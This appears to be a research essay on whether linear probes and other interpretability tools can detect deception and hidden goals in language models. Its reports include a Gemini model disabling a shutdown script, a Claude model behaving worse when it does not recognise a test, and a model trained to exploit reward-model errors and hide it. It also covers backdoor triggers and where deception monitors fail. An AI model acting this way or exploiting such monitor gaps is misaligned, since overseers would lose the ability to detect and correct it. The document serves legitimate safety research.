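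A deception probe can work well on one kind of lie and fail on others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe and tested them on four kinds of lie by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives the probes' AUROC on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. The quadratic probe is the polynomial above without the terms that multiply three or more values.

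| Probe | False claims about itself | Hiding the user's gender | Wrong answers in a harmful context | Denying hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression trained on the same kind of lie | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The quadratic probe's extra flexibility did not help. Averaged over the four kinds of lie and two depths, it scored 0.42 and logistic regression scored 0.47, both worse than chance. The scores of 0.12 and 0.13 show that both probes detected a strong signal but attached the wrong label to it, because reversing their predictions would raise those scores to 0.88 and 0.87.

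Logistic regression did well once it was trained on examples of the kind of lie being tested. The comparison is not quite like-for-like, because the probes in the last row read activations from a follow-up question in which the model denies having been deceptive. But a probe trained on other kinds of lie averaged only 0.41 on the same follow-up activations. So the information was linearly decodable, and the difficulty was finding a direction that works for every kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues also found that SAE features worked about as well as ordinary activations, a milder result than Google DeepMind's.

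*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the team picked the probes after seeing the results. Even so, the difference suggests that deception, like refusal, involves several directions, and that someone who doesn't know which kind of deception to expect may monitor the wrong direction.

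More data and larger probes have since given much better results. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. In most of them, a model gives an honest or dishonest answer and then replies to a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The paper then tested the resulting probes on AI agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. On one set of these tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%. The best monitor that reads the agent's actions as text reached 97.7% and takes far more compute.

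Performance rose with more training data and higher probe capacity. The most powerful probe was a small transformer that read activations from six layers and many tokens, so it could do better than a linear probe either because it is nonlinear or because it has more activations to work with. Even when both probes are trained on the same data, the size of the dataset matters, since a flexible probe may do better than a linear one with 163,000 examples and worse with 300.

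### Labels that nobody can check

All these comparisons depend on correct labels, and deception is hard to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. A false statement is deceptive only if the model believes it is false, and observers can't simply look up what a model believes.

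Many datasets avoid this problem by telling the model to lie. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probe on true facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Such a probe might detect that the model is playing a deceptive character, which may differ from what happens inside a model that deceives without being told to. One of their test sets also has only 54 examples.

Hollinsworth and colleagues label only statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation itself establishes the fact, the model states the fact once an incentive to lie is gone, or the model's training must have taught it the fact. Their training data relies almost entirely on the first kind, because the other two require work on each model. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but nearly all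 the transcripts are artificial, and only 5.5% contain written reasoning by the model.

A shortage of labels, more than a shortage of compute, limits which deception hypotheses researchers can test. Nonlinear probes need more labels than linear ones, so the shortage favours linear methods even when compute is plentiful.

### Whether the difference would change a decision

Average gains are a poor guide to whether the choice of probe matters, because a better monitor changes a safety judgement only if its performance crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its monitor catches 90% of harmful requests in every category. If the linear probe catches 85% in one category, a gain of ten percentage points there might decide the release, while an average gain of one point will rarely matter.

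A probe can also score well overall and still miss many cases at the threshold a monitor would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of Gemini agents at work. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. If a monitor with these rates checked a million turns, 100 of them deceptive, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms to catch 57 deceptions, or 10,000 to catch 19. A nonlinear probe that did better in this range could be valuable even if its AUROC were hardly higher. The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the Gemini records, so it could detect only what was visible in the text, not information present only in Gemini's activations.

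Developers can make a probe's blind spots less serious by combining it with other checks. Kramár and colleagues used a language model to classify the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain, and the combination made fewer errors than either alone. This only helps when the probe is uncertain. A long attack that barely changes a probe's average score would score about the same as a harmless prompt, so the probe would not flag it.

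Researchers have also found hidden objectives with existing tools. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and questioning the model. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This suggests that audits don't have to wait for nonlinear methods. But the successful teams could combine several kinds of evidence, so linear representations may not have been essential to their success. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a later study in which an automated auditor got no measurable advantage from tools that look inside the model.

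Their own experiment on hidden goals comes closest to showing that a weak method can lead to a wrong judgement. It used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models deny having a certain goal, but only one is lying. The two transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that reads only text cannot tell which model is lying. The team's most powerful probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in the same setting. It would have been wrong to conclude from that failure that the activations contained no sign of the lie. It is unclear whether nonlinearity made the difference, because the new probe also had far more training data and read more of the network.

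One failure of SAE features is similarly ambiguous. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features with labels such as "deception" failed to prevent models from lying strategically in a game. Someone who relied on those labels could have trusted a model that was lying. The paper suggests that either the automatic labels describe the features badly or the lying arises from computations spread across the network that individual features don't capture. Only the second explanation would support the claim of a linear blind spot. The same paper did find SAE features that distinguished between responses to prompts about insider trading.

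None of these studies documents a case in which a linear method classified a model as safe and a nonlinear method, using the same data and inputs, correctly classified it as unsafe. Such a case may exist, but finding one would require a nonlinear comparison and a reliable way to tell which method was right, and researchers usually lack the latter for deception.

### Known cases and unknown ones

The results for linear probes are mostly reassuring about behaviours that someone already knows how to produce and label, and much less informative about others. Suppose 90% of deceptive acts are of a familiar kind that a probe catches 99% of the time, and 10% are of an unfamiliar kind that it catches 5% of the time. A test made of familiar cases will show a 99% detection rate. The true rate is about 90% over all deceptive acts, and 5% for a model that has learned to deceive only in the unfamiliar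 way. Adding more familiar cases to the test would make the 99% estimate more precise but wouldn't help estimate the other two rates.

Researchers plant goals in models by briefly training them further on a narrow topic. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that such training leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. A goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such traces, so success at finding planted goals may overstate how well the same tools would find natural ones.

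A nonlinear probe doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that the real obstacle is generalisation. It considers a model whose harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that works roughly like a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic tool whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient probe trained on a feasible number of examples could predict new triggers better than by guessing. A flexible probe could still memorise its training examples perfectly, which would give researchers false confidence in it.

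This is a worst-case argument, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such triggers. The paper accepts that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail when the trigger is simpler. A model must also detect the trigger before acting on it, so a probe on a later layer might find the result stored in a simple form. The researcher would still need examples of the triggered behaviour to train the probe.

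The unfamiliar kind of deception could therefore be nonlinear, or it could be linear along a direction that nobody has thought to look for. Moustafa and colleagues' probes failed on lies that a new linear probe could detect, which is an example of the second possibility. A nonlinear baseline tests only for the first possibility, so testing for the second needs new kinds of examples, preferably from people who had no part in designing the probe.

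### How often researchers include a nonlinear baseline

No one seems to have counted how many safety studies compare a linear method with a nonlinear one on the same data, and without that count, no one can show that researchers systematically neglect nonlinear structure. Lee and colleagues did not record which of the papers that assume linearity also tried a nonlinear probe, and most of those papers are not about safety. The survey by Barez and colleagues discusses how complex a probe should be but leaves open whether current methods are suited to the most serious failures.

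Four of the five studies of monitors in this section tested nonlinear probes. Oldfield and colleagues, Moustafa and colleagues, and Hollinsworth and colleagues all trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations. Kramár and colleagues used both kinds but also changed how the probe combines tokens. Bajwa and Poesio compared two ways of finding a direction, three ways of combining tokens and three behaviours, all with linear classifiers. The proportion is not an estimate for the whole field, because a discussion of nonlinearity will seek out studies that test nonlinear probes.

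The evidence so far shows a lack of data rather than neglect of nonlinear structure. For harmful prompts, researchers have compared linear and nonlinear methods and found that the nonlinear ones do slightly better on average. For deception, the shortage of reliable labels would limit nonlinear methods even if everyone used them. The case for neglect is stronger for searches that don't start from a named property, because the standard tools for them are designed to find only directions. The probes and dictionaries in common use would probably miss a safety-relevant property if no one had thought to label it and the model didn't represent it as a sum of directions.

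Some researchers who build these dictionaries recognise the gap. McDougall and colleagues end their paper on Gemma Scope 2 with a list of open problems, including whether researchers can find "the 'dark matter' of truly nonlinear features" and whether SAEs can reveal that a model is planning deceptively or pursuing a hidden goal. They say they are less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures than about using SAEs on practical problems, such as debugging strange behaviour. This priority is reasonable if the missing structure is rare or harmless, but nobody has measured whether it is.

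Checking how often safety papers that use linear probes also try a nonlinear one would take little compute. Someone could record this for a random sample of 100 such papers, which would give the share for the field to within about 10 percentage points. They could then rerun the experiments from the papers that tried only linear probes, using a small MLP on the same activations. The results would be most useful if the researchers reported each kind of harm or deception separately, at a false-alarm rate acceptable for a real monitor.

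## Methods and policies that change what can be tested

Rerunning old experiments with a small nonlinear probe would test only properties that someone has already named and labelled. Researchers have proposed broader remedies, from choosing problems differently to training models that are easier to understand. Some make new kinds of hypotheses testable, while others only let researchers test the usual ones with fewer resources, which is useful but could strengthen the field's preference for them.

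### Starting from a task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and chooses a measurable stand-in, called a proxy task. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. It wants new methods only where the standard ones have failed on a task.

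Part of the reason was the team's disappointing experience with SAEs. For much of 2024 it had measured progress by how well an SAE of a given sparsity reconstructed activations, without knowing what lower error would make possible. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as detecting harmful intent, where plain linear probes beat SAEs.

The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector. The vector may also have contained something related to misalignment, and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts this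 but lists it as something to check.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Methods that look inside a frontier model take a lot of compute, so the team began with the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the team changed the prompt to put shutdown first, the model always complied, and the team stopped there. Confusion would explain this result well, but so would a weak preference for finishing the task that gives way to a firm enough order, and this low-compute test can't distinguish between the two.

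Trying simple methods first agrees with the theory of box searching, in which a searcher ranks boxes by probability of success per unit of effort. Proxy tasks also help with two of the conditions that turn low-effort searching into a bias, because they tie the work to something important and make failures visible. But if a linear probe does well enough on the proxy task, researchers following this rule have no reason to look for anything else, and the literature gains one more linear result. In the mountain experiment, finding a medium-value gem stopped people exploring in the same way. Running a nonlinear baseline on the same activations would weaken the effect.

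Deadlines can add to the bias. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, though it allows more time for slow experiments. The CLT whose compute Anthropic estimated for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours to train on one H100, so training alone would take 20 days on a machine with eight. A large company could use more chips, but a university group that copied the two-week rule would have to rule out the method before trying it.

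One commenter made a more general criticism of the change, arguing that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so before they had their theories. In its announcement, the team had already accepted that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and said that its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team expects researchers to do too much of it anyway, because they enjoy it.

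### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued the opposite soon afterwards in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the combined picture can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, often reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. This directly answers the streetlight problem, since researchers who don't suspect a nonlinear mechanism are assuming, without knowing it, that it isn't there.

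Gao also argues that future AI may differ greatly from current models, and that researchers can't tell when a safety technique will stop working if they don't know why it works.

Ambitious research also needs a way to measure progress. Gao suggests replacing a network's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, then checking whether the network still performs as well. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones. This weakens the incentive to be rigorous, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may report a circuit no more impressive than earlier ones. Gao proposes that the field give much more credit for rigour.

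One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model undermines the answer. The commenter had also become less optimistic about settling for good but uncertain arguments, because networks often compensate when a researcher removes a component. They still wanted the field to include ambitious research, since it seemed especially likely to produce new abilities. Another commenter thought that pragmatic methods have a lower ceiling, because developers who act on a warning signal also push models towards hiding it.

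### Training models with few connections

Gao's own research shows that an ambitious method can require a lot of compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many places.

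The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the fewest parts that could do it with every other part fixed at its average value. At the same overall accuracy, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary (dense) ones. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

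A different circuit shows why a complete description is useful. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a "bracket opened" signal over all earlier tokens and checks whether the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. With the same two brackets in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The model stores depth as a magnitude and reads it with a threshold, so knowing only which features were active would not have been enough to predict the failure.

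Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. At the same ratio, a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, approaching the largest known training run. Better training methods could greatly reduce the compute needed, but the team does not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. The team also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Explaining the circuits takes labour too, about a day for each of the three that the team explained by hand.

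To study models that already exist, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The team suggests doing this for a narrow set of texts related to deception or refusal, which would take far less compute than explaining a whole model.

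Bridges bring back some of the assumptions that the sparse models avoid. Each bridge is a linear map with a function that keeps only the largest values, much like an SAE, so information that such a map can't read from the dense model may never reach the sparse one. A sparse model might also learn a different mechanism from the dense model it imitates, and although the bracket result is encouraging, it is a single case.

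*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models, including a 70-million-parameter Pythia model used as a control. Weight sparsity thus lets researchers test a new kind of claim, about what a single weight does, though so far only in small networks built for the purpose.

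### Building concepts into a model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report a way to train for interpretability with much less compute. Their company, Guide Labs, built a system that labels text with more than 33,000 concepts and ran it on over a trillion tokens. The company then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to represent those concepts explicitly. A concept module sits between the main network and the final step that scores possible output tokens. Each score is exactly the sum of contributions from the labelled concepts and a remainder for everything else. Users can suppress a concept by reducing its contribution.

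The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. To measure how much it reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. They tested both ordinary language models and diffusion models, which learn by filling in masked tokens. The module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same across scales. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and sent less of their output through the remainder.

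Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, but those models had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap can't be attributed to the concept module. Training Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, nearly the same amount as Google DeepMind used for all of Gemma Scope. A frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would be some 1,500 times larger, so the claim of a fixed penalty still has to hold over a further range about as wide as the one already covered.

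Every concept is a direction, and the architecture makes its contribution to the output linear, which removes doubt about the last step of the computation. But the main network before the concept module is still an ordinary transformer, and the module doesn't explain how that network computes whether a concept is present. The labels also describe text, so a passage can be labeled "deception" because it is about deception, even if the model isn't deceiving its user. The method makes claims about named concepts much easier to test, but a hidden aim could still be in the remainder or in the layers before the module.

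### Asking a language model about activations

A different group of methods uses language models to read activations. An activation oracle is a copy of a model that researchers train to answer questions about the original's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a question, put placeholder tokens in front of it, and add one saved activation v at each placeholder:

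h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder after an early layer. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so the oracle can take in activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations. The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples. The oracles had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or identify the tokens just before or after the activation.

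Training took 10 H100 hours (about $30 at $3 per hour) for an 8-billion-parameter model, less than a tenth of the time for one large SAE on Gemma 2 9B. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it took 90 hours on a slightly newer chip.

An oracle can be convincing but wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on models in which other researchers had planted secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gives hints about a word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On another kind of secret, it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four such tasks. But the oracles often guess wrong, and their answers do not indicate how uncertain they are.

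An oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. One partial check is to ask about facts that never appear in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. For the open models, the oracle correctly named details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. It must have read some of these details from the activations, but not many.

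A failure to find something is even harder to interpret than a positive result. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An oracle's negative answer may therefore reflect its own training more than what the model represents.

### Turning activations into text and back

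Activation oracles need someone to ask the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training makes this error small on average:

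error = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. It writes several descriptions, and training favours those that let the reconstructor get closest to h.

Starting from untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers began with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of a text. At that point the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Because the descriptions start from one model's guesses about another, they have a bias that the team did not study closely.

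The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 H100 hours, at a cost of about $1,700. Reading activations is a larger compute problem. Each description has about 500 tokens, so explaining one activation takes roughly 500 times as much compute as producing it. To explain every activation in a 10,000-token conversation, the verbaliser would have to write 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full.

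Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their points barely affected the reconstruction, which is evidence against a private code between the two parts. The descriptions contained many false claims about the text, and further training did not reduce the rate. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens. These checks cover only claims about the text, which a reader can look up, unlike claims about what the model is planning.

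The team ran causal tests. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. About half the time, the model ended its next line with "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

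NLAs have also helped audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with NLAs found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The SAE in the comparison probably missed the motive behind the model's habits because its training data had too few examples of it, not because linear methods can't represent it. The SAE was trained on the same general text as the NLA, and it had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive. In an earlier study, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the data that had created the motive, so an SAE can apparently represent the concept when trained on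 enough examples. The NLA started from the altered model's own weights, which already contained what the model had learned about the scoring errors.

Even so, NLAs change what researchers can look for. They don't need a named property, as probes do, or have to describe activations as sums of directions, as SAEs do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs may in principle read information stored nonlinearly, but don't demonstrate this. NLAs also have the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted alignment maps, because a verbaliser with billions of parameters can compute things that the model itself never computed. In a fair test, researchers would plant a property in a model that nonlinear probes can read and linear ones can't, then compare the NLA's descriptions with those from a model without the property.

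An NLA could also miss information that a model can't express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for some behaviour, which a model may be unable to describe even when other methods can detect it. The choice of layer also affects the output, and text from NLAs at a later layer of the altered Haiku often mentioned the model's habits but not the motive.

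### Listing the words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens is a method for reading activations that takes far less compute. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to an activation would change the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones, and averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

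The compute can be estimated for Gemma 2 9B. One backward pass per prompt is needed for each of the 3,584 numbers in the final layer. If the prompts have 100 tokens, the total is about

1,000 × 3,584 × 100 × (1.85 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs,

or 0.0015% of the model's training compute. Each reading afterwards takes little more than two matrix multiplications. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, ran the method on a single Apple computer for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

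| Method | Compute to set up | Compute to read one activation | Needs a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 10 H100 hours (8 billion parameters) | A short answer | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | 576 H100 hours after the first stage (27 billion) | About 500 tokens of text | No |
| Jacobian lens | About 4 H100 hours, estimated (9 billion) | Two matrix multiplications | No |

Anthropic's researchers tested the lens by intervening on the directions it finds. When they suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" even when the model's output mentioned no suspicion of being tested, and removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".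 *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens finds something significant, but warns that explanations made after seeing the results are easy to overinterpret.

The lens takes little compute because it makes two familiar assumptions. Like attribution patching, it uses gradients, so it measures only the effect of small changes. It also averages over contexts. Suppose a direction raises the score for "refuse" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average is zero, so the word won't appear, even though the direction affects its score in every context. The researchers chose to average because they wanted concepts that a model is generally disposed to mention, but averaging makes the lens unsuitable for finding conditional mechanisms. The basic version is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token.

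The lens lets researchers test a new kind of hypothesis, about which concepts a model is ready to put into words, but it still relies on the assumption that each concept is a direction. Researchers are likely to use it more than the other two readers because it needs the least compute.

### What automation makes cheaper

AI agents can now do part of interpretability work. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of six research orientations, alongside the pragmatic and ambitious ones. In the hidden-motive test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the auditor. It questioned the target model, chose which activations to read and wrote its own report.

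Agents reduce the cost of labour more than the cost of compute, which makes compute-heavy methods relatively more expensive. Suppose a researcher's day costs $800. A probe experiment takes one day and almost no compute, so it costs about $800. An experiment with a CLT on Gemma 2 9B takes five days and $11,500 of compute, for a total of $15,500, or about 19 times as much. If agents cut labour costs by 90%, the probe experiment costs about $80 and the CLT experiment $11,900, almost 150 times as much. A team with a fixed budget would then have a stronger reason to run probes.

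The effect is different for methods that need a lot of labour and little compute. Researchers took a long time to work out the curve for line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and this kind of geometric analysis is one of the few ways to discover nonlinear structure. If such a project took 30 days, the same 90% cut would reduce its cost from $24,000 to $2,400. Whether automation widens the search depends on which of these jobs people give to agents.

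Agents can also show the streetlight effect. In the hidden-motive test, some auditors could search all of the target's training data, while others could search only the earliest part, which contained the documents that explained the motive. The auditors with less data did better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the agent expected the cause of misalignment to be in the later stages of training and so spent most of its searches there. Thousands of copies of one agent could all share that expectation, but thousands of human researchers would not all agree.

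Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability is held back mostly by the lack of good basic units for describing a network. If so, adding more agents that work with SAE features would produce more explanations in terms of those features but would not by itself supply better units.

### Shared tools and reserved funding

Shared tools let many researchers use work that only has to be done once. Neuronpedia now hosts the Jacobian lens, NLAs, a circuit tracer and Gemma Scope 2, so researchers can use them without training anything. This matters most for NLAs because they take the most compute. As with GPT-2 small, the danger is that whatever is available becomes the standard. A host could reduce this danger by including methods with different assumptions and publishing cases where their results conflict.

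Public compute would help most where the equipment is too expensive for one group. Many universities can afford a $30 oracle or a $1,700 NLA, but not to train weight-sparse models of useful size or keep the largest open models loaded for months. Services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric already share loaded models, but training a new SAE or NLA would also need storage and long runs close to the model.

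Money set aside for unfashionable hypotheses could fund a search for nonlinear features. Searching one layer of Gemma 2 9B for 131,072 of them, at the 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs estimated earlier, would take about 12,800 H100 hours, or $38,000. A modest grant could pay for that, but nobody has a standard way to train nonlinear feature detectors without labels and to distinguish real features from artifacts of the detectors. The grant would also have to pay for the time to develop a method and for checks on random networks, because funding compute alone would only produce larger versions of existing experiments.

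The terms of a grant matter as much as its size. In the mountain experiment, the medium-value gem did no harm when participants earned nothing by copying others. A funder could get some of the same effect by paying for the first test of a neglected hypothesis whatever the result, and by requiring researchers to publish failures. If the grant also required them to choose cases at random from those where linear methods had failed, the results would show how often the expensive method finds something. The funder could use that rate to decide how much to set aside next time.
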